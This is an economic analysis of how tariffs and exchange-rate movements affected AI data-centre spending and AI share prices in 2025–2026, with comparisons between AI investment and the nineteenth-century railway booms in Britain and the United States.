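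The $42 billion of tariff-free imports in November 2025 gives an idea of how much the computer exemption is worth. A 10% duty on them would have cost importers $4.2 billion in that month alone, or about $50 billion a year. The duty companies actually paid came from the computers outside the exemption. If these were worth another $2 billion and paid 20%, the effective rate on all computer imports was

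0.4 ÷ 44 = 0.9%

The $2 billion is only an illustration, but the rate would stay below 2% even if the true amount were twice as large.

Companies also brought purchases forward before the tariffs of April 2025. The surge in computer imports in the first quarter of that year, at an annual rate of 236%, amounts to about 35% within the quarter, compared with 19.5% for real business investment in computers. If imports had grown only as fast as investment, they would have been 12% lower:

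1 − 1.195 ÷ 1.354 = 0.12

On this rough estimate, companies stockpiled about a week and a half of imports. The amount could be smaller, because some growth in imports may have had nothing to do with tariffs. It could also be larger if companies installed some of the machines early instead of storing them.

A purchase brought forward raises imports in one quarter and lowers them in a later one, but no slump followed in the annual data. Apricitas found that real imports of computers, parts and accessories reached a record annual rate of nearly $400 billion in late 2025, and imports of large computers more than tripled over a year. Underlying demand was evidently growing much faster than stockpiling could explain. Importers may again ship goods early, on a smaller scale, in early 2027 because of the tariffs that USTR proposed in November, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section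 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

### Metals and electrical equipment

The exemption for computers doesn't cover the rest of a data centre. The metals tariffs can apply to steel frames, aluminium ducts and copper cables, as well as some transformers and switchgear (the equipment that controls and distributes electricity).

In April 2026 the US government changed how it calculates its tariffs on imported metals (Federal Register, *Strengthening Actions Taken To Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, 2026). Importers of many manufactured products had previously paid the metals tariff only on the value of the metal inside. They now generally pay a duty on the full value of the product, according to the trade lawyers Diaz and Pirson in *New Executive Order Adjusting Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026).

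An imported transformer worth $1 million might contain $300,000 of steel and copper. Under the old method, a 50% duty on the metal would be $150,000, and a 10% general tariff on the remaining $700,000 would add $70,000, for a total of $220,000, or 22% of the transformer's value. Under the new method, the importer pays more if the rate for transformers is above 22% and less if it is below.

The change exempted products containing 15% or less steel, aluminium or copper from the metals tariffs and lowered the rate to 10% for those made abroad entirely with American metal, according to Willson International's *U.S. Administration Adjusts Section 232 Tariffs for Steel, Aluminum, and Copper* (2026). Products outside the metals tariffs may still be subject to a country tariff. JETRO lists power transformers among the main Brazilian manufactured goods subject to a 25% tariff, and expected a further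 12.5% forced-labour tariff to bring the total to 37.5% for most such goods.

### The cost of a data centre

The table below applies the formula to a data centre, using Deloitte's estimate that servers make up about 60% of the cost. The other cost shares, the imported portions and the 20% rate on electrical equipment are assumptions, as is the full pass-through of the duty to buyers.

| | Share of project cost | Portion imported | Imports as share of project cost | Effective tariff rate | Added cost |
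|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 60% | 90% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Electrical equipment | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 20% | 1.5% |
| Steel, aluminium and copper | 5% | 40% | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Labour, land and everything else | 20% | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 63.5% | | 2.5% |

Tariffs add $25 million to a project that would cost $1 billion without them. Servers are by far the largest import but add nothing to that amount. If the 10% rate on other goods from Taiwan applied to servers, they alone would add 5.4% to the project's cost, more than twice as much as everything else combined.

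The formula leaves out one effect. When a tariff makes foreign steel more expensive, American steelmakers can raise their prices too. If domestic suppliers of metals and electrical equipment raised their prices by as much as the tariffs, the added cost would be

15% × 20% + 5% × 50% = 5.5%

This is an upper limit for these assumptions, since competition usually keeps domestic suppliers from raising their prices by the full tariff. The government collects no duty on domestic goods, so customs revenue understates what tariffs cost the buyer.

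### The proposed tariffs on memory

The exemption for memory chips may not last. Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration was preparing a "targeted" tariff policy for semiconductors. Companies that produced in the United States would pay nothing, and others should expect duties. Later that month *AI*, by the technology writer Parekh (2026), summarised Wall Street Journal reporting that tariffs on memory were coming.

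By 6 December there was still no general tariff on memory. Two days earlier, after a ceremony at a TSMC site in Arizona, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, on companies that don't build factories in the United States (Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). He gave no date or list of products.

USTR's proposal of 25 November is more concrete, but it concerns excess manufacturing capacity in general. Lee puts the possible duty on Korean goods at up to 25%, subject to exemptions and existing trade commitments. Those commitments appear to lower the maximum to 15%, since Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that cap for South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Yonhap's *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026) reports that most affected Korean goods are already subject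 to a 12.5% tariff, so the increase would be at most 2.5 percentage points. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

A memory tariff would be expensive for data centres. If memory makes up 30% of spending, comes entirely from abroad and pays 25%, the added cost is

0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%

The result depends heavily on whether the tariff covers memory inside finished servers. If the tariff applied only to separate chips and modules, and only a fifth of the memory arrived in that form, the added cost would be 1.5%.

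American buyers would probably bear most of such a tariff, because they have almost no alternative to imported memory. Parekh notes that the United States has one commercial memory plant, Micron's in Virginia, which makes older chips for cars, defence and industry. Micron's first new factory in Idaho is due to start increasing production in mid-2027, and its New York site not until 2030. SK Hynix expects to mass-produce HBM in Indiana only in the second half of 2029, and its subsidiary Solidigm has cancelled two flash-memory plants in New York that would have cost about $45 billion.

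The promised relief for companies that invest in the United States could make the tariff much smaller in practice. Micron and SK Hynix both have American projects under way and might qualify. In describing the relief, Lutnick did not specify how much a company would have to build, or whether the relief would cover all its imports or only an amount linked to its American output.

### The dollar's fall and recovery

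The dollar index measures the dollar against six other major currencies, and the euro makes up more than half of the basket. The index fell by about 9% in 2025. The decline continued into January 2026, and the dollar lost 1.3% on 27 January alone (Edwards, 2026, *Gold is going up because Trump is talking down the dollar*). By 19 November the index had climbed to 103.97, its highest level since April 2025, according to Reuters.

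| Date | Dollar index | Dollars per euro |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 108.5 | 1.04 |
| End of 2025 | 98.3 | 1.17 |
| Late January 2026 | about 96 | 1.20 |
| 23 November 2026 | 103.9 | 1.10 |

The index had regained more than half of its 2025 loss but was still about 4% lower than at the end of 2024. Expectations of higher US interest rates supported the dollar, as did investors looking for safety when AI shares fell.

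The WSJ Dollar Index, which covers more currencies, shows a smaller recovery. It reached its low of 93.64 on 27 January, according to Dow Jones' *The WSJ Dollar Index Falls 0.30% to 96.94* (2026). By 4 November it had risen only 3.5% and was 0.3% below its level a year earlier.

Neither index is ideal for AI equipment. The six-currency index leaves out the Taiwan dollar, the Korean won, the Malaysian ringgit and the Mexican peso, the currencies of the main suppliers. Over 2025 as a whole, the Taiwan dollar and the won gained much less against the US dollar than the euro did, so the 9% fall overstates the pressure on Asian suppliers.

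### Dollar pricing and pass-through

Chipmakers and server manufacturers sell mostly in dollars, even to buyers outside the United States. Dollar prices let customers compare suppliers, and manufacturers also buy many of their components in dollars. When the dollar falls, a non-US supplier receives less in its own currency until it can raise its dollar price.

How much a supplier loses when its currency rises depends on its local costs. Suppose a Taiwanese chipmaker sells a chip for $100 and pays costs of $41, all in Taiwan dollars. If the Taiwan dollar rises by 1%, its costs rise to $41.41 and its profit margin falls by about 0.4 percentage points, from 59% to 58.6%. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, has told investors to expect the same fall in its gross margin for each 1% rise in the Taiwan dollar.

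A company that assembles servers might sell one for $100, spend $90 on components priced in dollars and $7 on local wages and other costs, and keep $3. A 10% fall in the dollar would raise the local costs to $7.78 and cut the profit to $2.22, a loss of about a quarter. The company could restore its dollar profit by raising its price by less than 1%, while the chipmaker would need an increase of nearly 5%. Even suppliers that pass on all their higher costs would therefore raise prices by much less than the dollar's fall.

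TSMC's results suggest that it absorbed much of the pressure from the Taiwan dollar's sharp rise in the second quarter of 2025. Its gross margin slipped only from 58.8% to 58.6% that quarter because fuller factories and lower production costs offset most of the loss. These figures don't show how much TSMC changed individual customers' prices, which it keeps confidential.

US computer prices give a rough measure of pass-through across the market. A 9% fall in the dollar makes foreign currency about 10% more expensive. With 90% of servers imported and full pass-through, computer prices would have risen by about 9%. BEA's figures imply an increase of only 1.8% over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025:

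1.8 ÷ 9 = 0.2

Pass-through was thus about a fifth if the exchange rate caused the whole increase. It was lower if memory prices caused some of it, and higher if falling costs elsewhere offset part of the currency effect. Errors in the price index make this estimate even less certain.

Exchange rates explain almost none of the rise in memory prices. Server memory was on course to cost six times as much at the end of 2026 as in mid-2025, while full pass-through of the dollar's fall would have added about 10%. Prices kept rising as the dollar recovered during 2026, even though the stronger dollar gave Korean manufacturers room to cut them. SK Hynix's gross margin reached 83% in its latest quarter, according to Parekh, so the company was unlikely to be raising prices to make up for a currency loss.

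Construction outside the United States is more sensitive to the exchange rate, because builders charge in local currency. A data-centre building in Germany priced at €100 million would have cost $120 million in late January 2026 and about $110 million in late November. An American company would record less capex at the November rate for the same building. The exchange rate affects only the foreign part of the company's spending, and mostly buildings and labour, since servers are usually priced in dollars.

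### The size of the two effects

Capex at the five largest hyperscalers grew by about 72% a year up to the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If tariffs added 2.5% to costs within a single year, growth without them would have been

1.72 ÷ 1.025 = 1.68

or 68%. Using the upper limit of 5.5% for the cost of tariffs lowers it to 63%. Both results overstate the effect, because the companies also build outside the United States. A tariff also raises growth only in the period when it arrives. If the rate then stays the same, it keeps costs higher but adds nothing further to growth.

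For the dollar, the same data centre gives an import share of 54% for servers. If the dollar's fall made foreign currency 10% more expensive and suppliers passed on a quarter of this, the added cost was

0.54 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 1.4%

Growth would then have been about 70% instead of 72%. Full pass-through would lower it to 63%, but the evidence from computer prices makes that unlikely.

The weak dollar therefore inflated capex in 2025, but only slightly. If a falling dollar had been a major cause of rising capex, spending growth should have slowed once the dollar stopped falling. Instead, the four largest hyperscalers' capex grew by 84% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the WSJ Dollar Index ended the period almost where it began.

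The tariff effect could still become large. If servers lost their exemption and faced a 15% tariff, the highest rate USTR has proposed for Taiwan, a data centre would cost about 8% more (0.54 × 0.15 = 0.081). That increase would probably exceed the combined effect so far of the dollar's fall and the tariffs on metals and electrical equipment, but it would be less than a tenth of the growth in capex over the past year.

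## AI share prices in other currencies, in gold and after inflation

The dollar's fall in 2025 barely raised the price of servers, but it offset most of foreign investors' gains on American shares. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, returned 18% in dollars that year, including dividends, but 4% in euros.

In *2025*, the hedge-fund founder Ray Dalio (2026) considered the falling value of money a bigger story than US shares, and especially AI shares, which most people regarded as the year's great investment. His reason was that looking at returns through a weak currency "makes them look stronger than they really are". The conversions are correct, but they matter mainly to foreign holders. An American who spends dollars still earned about 15% after inflation in 2025.

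### Converting the 2025 return

The formula for a return in another currency is

return = (1 + return in dollars) × (1 + change in the dollar's value) − 1

The dollar lost 12% against the euro, so each dollar bought 12% fewer euros at the end of the year than at the start:

1.18 × 0.88 = 1.04

Subtracting 12 from 18 would give 6%, which is too high because the currency loss applies to the gain as well as to the original investment. The method also works for gold. Its price rose by 65% in dollars, so

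1.18 ÷ 1.65 = 0.72

and an investor who measured wealth in ounces lost 28%. Dalio's figures for the main currencies are below.

| Measured in | Change in the dollar's value, 2025 | S&P 500 return, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | – | +18% |
| Yen | −0.3% | +17% |
| Renminbi | −4% | +13% |
| Euros | −12% | +4% |
| Swiss francs | −13% | +3% |
| Gold | −39% | −28% |

The Nasdaq Composite depends more on AI, because it weights companies by market value and Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are among the largest. Before dividends, it rose by 20% in dollars in 2025 and by about 6% in euros, but fell by about 27% in gold.

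The 4% gain applies only to investors who did not hedge their currency risk. A European fund can hedge by agreeing in advance to sell dollars at a fixed exchange rate. The cost is roughly the gap between American and European short-term interest rates, about two percentage points in 2025, so a fund that hedged kept most of the 18%.

Dalio also pointed out that US shares did worse than shares elsewhere. In dollar terms, European shares beat American ones by 23%, Chinese shares by 21% and Japanese shares by 10%, according to a summary by Morningstar (2026). The ranking is the same in any currency, because converting two returns multiplies both by the same number. This makes it better evidence than the conversion into euros against the idea that AI made American shares the best investment of 2025.

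### 2026 and the autumn sell-off

In the first two months of 2026, the dollar kept falling and precious metals kept rising, but the S&P 500 was flat. In *Investment themes so far in 2026*, the economist Brooks (2026) called this period "2025 on steroids".

Then the dollar recovered. Xinhua's *美元指数3日上涨* (2026) gives a rate of $1.0816 per euro on 3 December, compared with about $1.174 at the end of 2025, so the dollar had gained 8.5%. The S&P 500 rose from 6,845.50 to 7,405.98 over the same period, and the Nasdaq from 23,242 to 24,773, using the December closes in Xinhua's *纽约股市三大股指3日涨跌不一* (2026). In euros, the S&P 500's gain of 8.2% becomes

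1.082 × 1.085 = 1.174

or 17%. Gold fell from about $4,320 an ounce to $3,733, so in gold the S&P 500 gained 25%.

These gains remained after a severe sell-off in AI shares. On 6 October the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 closed at records of 27,599.79 and 7,818.95 (The Straits Times, *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings*, 2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, partly because investors feared that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would lead to limits on data-centre construction (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout*, 2026). By 20 November it had fallen to 22,617.73, 18% below its record (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). It then regained some ground before falling again on 4 December to 24,186.78, 12% below its record (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).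 The S&P 500 was then 7% below its October record.

The last two columns below start from the closing prices on 4 November, the day before the plunge, and use that day's exchange rates from Xinhua's *美元指数4日下跌* (2026). All figures exclude dividends, which add about one percentage point a year to the S&P 500's return.

| Measured in | S&P 500, 2026 to 3 December | Nasdaq, 2026 to 3 December | S&P 500, 4 November to 3 December | Nasdaq, 4 November to 3 December |
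|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | +8% | +7% | −3.7% | −3.7% |
| Yen | +11% | +9% | −2.3% | −2.4% |
| Euros | +17% | +16% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Swiss francs | +16% | +15% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| Gold | +25% | +23% | – | – |

An American who held either index through those four weeks lost nearly 4%, while a German lost almost nothing. The dollar index rose by 2.4% in November, its strongest month since July 2025, as traders bet on higher US interest rates (Reuters' *Dollar hovers near 20-month high ahead of US labour data* (2026)). The stronger dollar gave foreign owners of individual AI shares much less protection. Nvidia's share price fell by more than 40% between 6 October and 20 November, too much for any plausible currency gain to offset.

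### What an exchange rate measures

Euros and gold both make 2026 look a far better year for American shares than 2025. After US inflation the order is reversed. Consumer prices rose by a little under 3% in 2025, so the S&P 500's real return was

1.18 ÷ 1.027 = 1.15

or 15%. They rose by about 4% between December 2025 and October 2026, which reduces the 8% gain in 2026 to 4%, or about 5% with dividends. An American household that sold its shares to buy a car or pay rent did much better in 2025, whatever had happened to the euro.

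A German household should subtract German inflation from its euro return. With prices rising by about 2%, its 4% return in 2025 was a real gain of about 2%. The two households owned the same shares, and both returns are correct. Dalio says investors should normally hedge to the mix of currencies that carries the least risk for them, which implies that the right measure depends on the investor.

A weaker dollar makes imports and foreign holidays more expensive for Americans. Dalio notes that this affects inflation with a lag. Once the higher import prices reach the shops, the consumer price index includes them, so someone who subtracts both inflation and the exchange-rate loss counts them twice.

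The exchange rate also affects profits. Dalio attributed the S&P 500's 2025 return to a 12% rise in earnings, a rise of about 5% in the price investors paid for each dollar of earnings, and a 1% dividend yield. American companies convert their foreign profits into dollars, so part of the 12% came from currency. Companies earn money throughout the year, so this effect depends on the average exchange rate and is smaller than year-end rates suggest. Suppose a company makes 40% of its profit abroad, and foreign currencies are on average 5% stronger than the year before. Its total profit in dollars then rises by 2% without extra sales. On these assumptions, currency explains about a sixth of the earnings growth, though American shareholders can spend this gain like any other.

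The timing also suggests that a falling dollar was not driving share prices. The S&P 500 was flat in early 2026 while the dollar fell and gold rose. By 4 November, the dollar index was 3% above its level at the end of 2025, yet the S&P 500 was up 12%. From the end of 2024 to 3 December 2026, the S&P 500 rose by 26% in dollars, 21% in euros and 18% after US inflation. Most of the gap that Dalio described was temporary for investors who kept their shares.

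### Gold as a yardstick

Exchange rates compare one government's money with another's, so they cannot show a loss of value common to all currencies. Prices in gold can, and every major currency fell against gold in 2025. Dalio calls gold the second-largest reserve currency and the only major one that no government issues. In Kitco's *‘Gold is now the second-largest currency’* (2026), he attributed its rise to central banks and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) accumulating a "safer kind of money". Gold's value does not depend on a borrower's ability to repay, as the value of a bond or bank deposit does.

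Consumer price indexes leave out the prices of land, houses and shares, which many wealthy savers want to buy. Gold is also an alternative to owning shares. For an investor choosing between the two at the start of 2025, the −28% is the right figure, because shares left them with 28% less than gold would have.

Kalinic (2026) reports in *It's Not the Same Dollar* that the technical analyst Francis Hunt believes rising share indexes largely reflect the falling value of money, and that US shares measured in gold peaked in 1999. Hunt is right that US shares have since fallen against gold. The S&P 500 was worth more than five ounces of gold in March 2000 and about two in early December 2026.

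But a ratio of shares to gold depends on the price of gold as much as on the price of shares. Between January 1980 and the summer of 1999, gold fell by about 70% while US consumer prices more than doubled. Shares looked expensive when priced in gold in 1999 partly because gold was unusually cheap. Hunt's chart therefore shows that gold has been the better investment since then, but not that shareholders can afford less.

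Gold is a poor measure of what money buys, even over short periods. If its 65% rise in 2025 had reflected the dollar's lost purchasing power, an American would have needed $165 at the end of the year to buy what $100 bought at the start, but the actual figure was about $103. In 2026 gold fell by 14% while consumer prices rose by 4%.

Gold also responds to events that have little to do with shop prices. *Gold risks falling into the low $3,000s* (Christensen, 2026) cites the market analyst Alex Kuptsikevich, who noted that gold had its worst month since 2016 in November, as investors sold it to cover losses on shares. Higher interest rates also hurt its price, because gold pays no interest. Kitco's *Gold climbs toward $3,800, silver gains* (2026) reports that gold fell below $3,650 on 4 December, then climbed to almost $3,800 after weak US employment figures made further rate rises less likely.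 That rise reduced the value of US salaries, measured in gold, by about 4% within hours.

### The Nasdaq in 2000 and 2026

General inflation matters little over a single year of the AI boom, but it has a large effect on comparisons with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. The Nasdaq reached its highest close of that period, 5,048.62, on 10 March 2000. The consumer price index was 171.2 that month and 337.511 in October 2026, so the peak in October 2026 dollars is

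5,048.62 × 337.511 ÷ 171.2 = 9,953

| | Nasdaq | Multiple of the 2000 peak, nominal | Multiple of the 2000 peak, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 October 2026 | 27,600 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 December 2026 | 24,187 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

Adjusting for inflation cuts the nominal multiple by about half. From the 2000 peak to the 2026 record, the index grew by 6.6% a year in nominal terms and 3.9% after inflation. Excluding dividends, someone who bought at the 2000 peak broke even in nominal terms in April 2015, but not until January 2018 after inflation.

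Adjusting for inflation barely changes the size of the sell-off. If consumer prices rose as much in November as in October, the Nasdaq's 12% fall from its record becomes 13% in real terms. The index lost 78% in the two and a half years after March 2000, so the 2026 decline is still small by comparison.

After inflation, the index is 2.4 times as high as in March 2000, but the companies in it have changed and their profits have grown. The rise therefore doesn't mean that shares are 2.4 times as overpriced. Whether they are expensive depends on their prices relative to the companies' earnings.

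### Price-to-earnings ratios

A share's price-to-earnings ratio (P/E) is its price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A $100 share with $5 of yearly profit has a P/E of 20. If every price in the economy doubles, the share costs $200, the profit per share is $10, and the P/E is still 20. Converting both figures into euros or gold at the same rate does not change it either. The 5% rise in the S&P 500's P/E in 2025 was therefore the same in dollars, euros and gold, and Dalio's argument about weak money does not apply to it.

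The ordinary P/E can mislead for another reason, which is that profits swing with the economy. A recession can make shares look expensive by cutting profits for a year, and a boom can make them look cheap. The economist Robert Shiller's cyclically adjusted ratio (CAPE) reduces this problem by using ten years of profits:

CAPE = price today ÷ average yearly earnings over the past ten years, in today's dollars

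The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) divides today's share price by average earnings over the past ten years, so the earlier earnings must be converted into today's money. Suppose a share costs $300. The company earned $8 a share each year in the first half of the decade and $10 in the second half, and prices rose by 25% between the two. The earlier $8 is worth $10 in today's dollars, so average real earnings are $10 and CAPE is 30. Averaging the nominal figures would give $9 and a ratio of about 33, making the share look more expensive than it is.

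### Old asset costs in today's profits

Inflation can still distort both ratios through depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and equipment. Accountants base this charge on the original purchase price, so if replacement costs have risen since, the charge is too small and reported profit is too high.

Consider a company worth $600 million that reports a profit of $20 million after deducting $10 million of depreciation. Its P/E is 30. If its equipment now costs 22% more to replace, which is how much consumer prices rose over the five years to October 2026, the charge should be $12.2 million. Profit falls to $17.8 million and the P/E rises to

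600 ÷ 17.8 = 34

CAPE doesn't remove this error. It restates each year's profit in today's dollars but leaves the old costs inside that profit as they were.

For AI companies, depreciation based on purchase prices can be too low or too high. Memory bought in early 2025 would cost several times as much to replace in late 2026, so depreciation on it is too low. Depreciation on older processors is too high because the price of a given amount of peak computing power from AI chips fell by about 31% a year up to the end of 2025. The overall error depends on a company's mix of memory and processors and the age of each.

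Across the whole market, the distortion probably explains little of the difference between 2000 and 2026. Consumer prices rose by 33% in the ten years to March 2000 and by 40% in the ten years to October 2026, so old costs affect profits to a similar degree in both periods.

### CAPE compared with the dot-com peak

*Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) gives the S&P 500's CAPE, the ratio of share prices to average real profits over the previous ten years, as 40.3 in a chart dated 9 September 2026. The ratio had averaged 32.6 over the previous ten years. Its dot-com peak was 44.2 in late 1999, and it was still about 43 in March 2000. By this measure, shares were about 9% cheaper in September 2026 than at the 1999 peak, a far smaller gap than the Nasdaq's price level suggests.

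EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) noted that the CAPE ratio was already close to its dot-com peak by December 2025. The ratio has probably fallen since September. If the S&P 500 was near its October record in September, its decline to 7,297 on 4 December brings CAPE down to about 38.

CAPE may overstate how expensive the market is, because it gives little weight to a recent surge in profits. In early October analysts expected S&P 500 earnings for the third quarter to be 30.6% higher than a year earlier, and those of technology companies to be 66.5% higher. Share prices had risen by about 16% over the same year. Relative to that quarter's profits, shares had become cheaper even as the index reached a record:

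1.16 ÷ 1.306 = 0.89

Whether recent profits or the ten-year average is the better guide depends on how long the boom lasts. Nvidia and the memory makers earn much of their money from the hyperscalers' capex and from the shortage it has created. If spending slows or memory becomes plentiful, their profits could fall quickly, and CAPE's low weight on 2026 would be justified. If AI raises profits across the economy for years, the ratio will come down without share prices falling.

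High valuations say little about the next one to five years, by Leger's account, but more about longer periods. Leger's model, which is based on CAPE, predicts that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year over the next 16 years. That is a nominal figure. If inflation averages 2.5%, the real return is

1.013 ÷ 1.025 = 0.988

or a loss of 1.2% a year, which adds up to 17% over the whole period. Dalio's estimate at the start of 2026 was higher, at about 4.7% a year, though still slightly below what he expected from bonds.

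Comparisons between shares and bonds often mix real and nominal figures. Dividing 1 by a CAPE of 40.3 gives average real earnings of 2.5% of the share price. The ten-year US government bond had a nominal yield of 5.02% on 4 December, which is about 2.5% in real terms if inflation is 2.5%. Bonds therefore appear to yield twice as much as shares only when their nominal yield is compared with real earnings.

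## Railway building in Britain and the United States

American railways spent about $420 million on track, buildings and rolling stock in 1871. At October 2026 consumer prices, that is about $12 billion, less than three weeks of Amazon's capex. The same share of today's GDP would be about $1.8 trillion, more than twice what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

Share of GDP is the better guide to how large a boom was for its time, and on that measure AI investment is still smaller than both great railway booms of the nineteenth century. The investment that Klein counts came to 2.5% of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 5.5% for American railways in 1871 and 7.3% for British railways in 1847. Adjusting for how quickly each kind of asset loses value widens the gap.

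### The British Railway Mania

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and over the next seven years investors paid for enough new lines to more than triple the network. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) collects modern historians' estimates of investment, GDP and prices. Investment as a share of GDP and the miles opened each year follow from those figures.

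| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles opened | Consumer price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 104 | 118 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 293 | 115 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 595 | 121 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 909 | 141 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 1,400 | 115 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 687 | 105 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 589 | 102 |

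British railway shares peaked in mid-1845, spending on construction peaked in 1847, and openings of new lines peaked in 1848. Companies kept building long after their shares had begun to fall because a half-finished line would have earned them nothing.

Railway spending was the same in 1850 as in 1845, but consumer prices had fallen by 11%, so real investment was 13% higher. In 1847 consumer prices rose by 17%, probably because food was scarce. Adjusting for consumer prices reduces the growth of railway investment that year from 46% to 26%, while adjusting for wholesale prices reduces it to 30%. Neither index is an own-price deflator, which would track the price of building railways. A food shortage affects that price only indirectly, through wages.

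Parliament had to approve each line because companies needed legal power to make landowners sell. These approvals are a poor measure of investment. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, found that Parliament approved about 8,000 miles during the mania and that companies had built only about half of them by the early 1850s. Mitchell (1964), in *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth*, warned against an older table that seems to put railway spending above £10 million in both 1833 and 1835. The table lists the eventual cost of the lines authorised in those years, when actual spending was £0.8 million and £1.6 million. Treating the total value of announced data-centre projects as investment is the same mistake.

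At its peak, railway building took half of all British investment. Mitchell thought the money came from new saving, funds that investors brought home from abroad, and a fall in other investment, probably in stocks of goods.

### Where the 6% comes from

In July 2025 the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky estimated that spending on AI data centres had reached 1.2% of GDP, about 20% of the American railway peak of 6% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many later comparisons use the same 6% figure.

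In an article carried by Advisor Perspectives in October 2025, the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox divided historical spending by GDP estimates from MeasuringWorth and found a peak "approaching 6%". The spending figures come from Ulmer (1960), *Appendices and Index to "Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities"*. They are in dollars and exclude land, so the percentage depends on the choice of GDP estimates. The table below uses those in *us 1790 to 2006 annual gdp gdp per* (2016).

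| Year | Railway spending | Nominal GDP | Share of GDP | Railway spending in 1929 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | $380 million | $7.79 billion | 4.9% | $747 million |
| 1871 | $420 million | $7.68 billion | 5.5% | $828 million |
| 1872 | $379 million | $8.21 billion | 4.6% | $694 million |
| 1873 | $262 million | $8.68 billion | 3.0% | $470 million |
| 1874 | $148 million | $8.43 billion | 1.8% | $282 million |
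| 1875 | $105 million | $8.05 billion | 1.3% | $211 million |
| 1876 | $104 million | $8.21 billion | 1.3% | $222 million |

The 6% is therefore a rounded-up figure for a single year. Railway spending averaged 3.2% of GDP over the seven years in the table, and Fox found an average of 2.4% for the 1870s and 1880s together. AI's 2.5% is less than half the railways' share in their peak year but about equal to their average over those two decades.

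### How secure the estimates are

The numerator and the denominator are both uncertain. Ulmer had samples of railway accounts for only about one year in three before 1912, and filled the gaps using changes in the miles of track in operation. To test the method, Ulmer applied it to 1912–28, when actual spending was known. The average error was 12% and the largest 46%, and the estimates moved in the wrong direction in seven years out of sixteen. Nine-year averages were more accurate, so Ulmer relied on those and advised against using single-year estimates, which a claim about the peak year depends on.

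The economic historian Fishlow (1966), in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, argued that Ulmer's total was also too low. Nineteenth-century railways counted replacement locomotives and cars as running costs, so the capital accounts that Ulmer used left them out. Fishlow estimated investment from 1870 to 1910 at $12.3 billion, about 15% more than Ulmer's figure. If the missing amount was spread evenly, the share for 1871 would be 6.3%.

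GDP figures are no more reliable. Government statisticians did not define or collect GDP before the 1930s, so every earlier figure is a later reconstruction from scattered records, as Johnston and Williamson point out in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-Present*. Two widely used reconstructions of real gross national product, a close relative of GDP, differ widely for the years that matter here. The economist Christina Romer's series grows by 0.6% in 1871 and 16.4% in 1872, according to *Real US GNP Growth Rates 1870–1913 in Romer* (2011). Nathan Balke and Robert Gordon's series grows by 4.6% and 4.1%, according to *Real US GNP Growth Rates 1870–1913 in Balke and Gordon* (2011). The levels of GNP in the two series are 14% apart for 1871 but within 2% of each other for 1873.

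Given errors of this size, the peak share could plausibly have been between about 4.5% and 6.5%. The popular figure is within that range, but the data aren't precise enough to justify a decimal place, as in "6.0%". The British figures are based on similar reconstructions. Odlyzko notes that the estimates show GDP growing by almost 6% in 1839, a year that contemporaries considered a depression.

### One year's spending in 2026 dollars

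The consumer price index, with 1967 as 100, was 36 in 1871 and about 1,010 in October 2026. Prices were thus 28 times as high, and the railways' spending in 1871 becomes

$420 million × 1,010 ÷ 36 = $11.8 billion

US GDP is about $32.5 trillion in 2026. Taking the same share of it gives

$420 million ÷ $7.68 billion × $32.5 trillion = $1.78 trillion

The second answer is about 150 times the first. Nominal GDP has grown 4,230-fold since 1871 and prices only 28-fold, and the ratio between the two is the growth of the real economy. There are about 8.3 times as many Americans as in 1871, and each produces about 18 times as much:

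8.3 × 18 = 150

The consumer-price method does not account for this growth. It gives $11.8 billion as the modern equivalent of what $420 million would have bought in ordinary goods, a reasonable but rough estimate, since few of the goods in a modern household's budget existed in 1871. The method is useless for judging whether an investment was large for the country making it. The four largest hyperscalers' planned $730 billion is 62 times what all American railways spent in 1871 when adjusted for consumer prices, but 41% as large when both are measured as shares of GDP.

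Odlyzko prefers to measure large projects as a share of GDP because price indexes leave out the rise in living standards. Even this share may understate the burden on a poor country, where most income went on food and shelter. Tax revenue is closer to the income people could spare, and British railway investment in 1847 equalled about 73% of it. The same percentage of American tax revenue in 2009 was $3.7 trillion, while the share of GDP that Britain invested in railways in 1847 would have been $1.1 trillion in the American economy of 2009.

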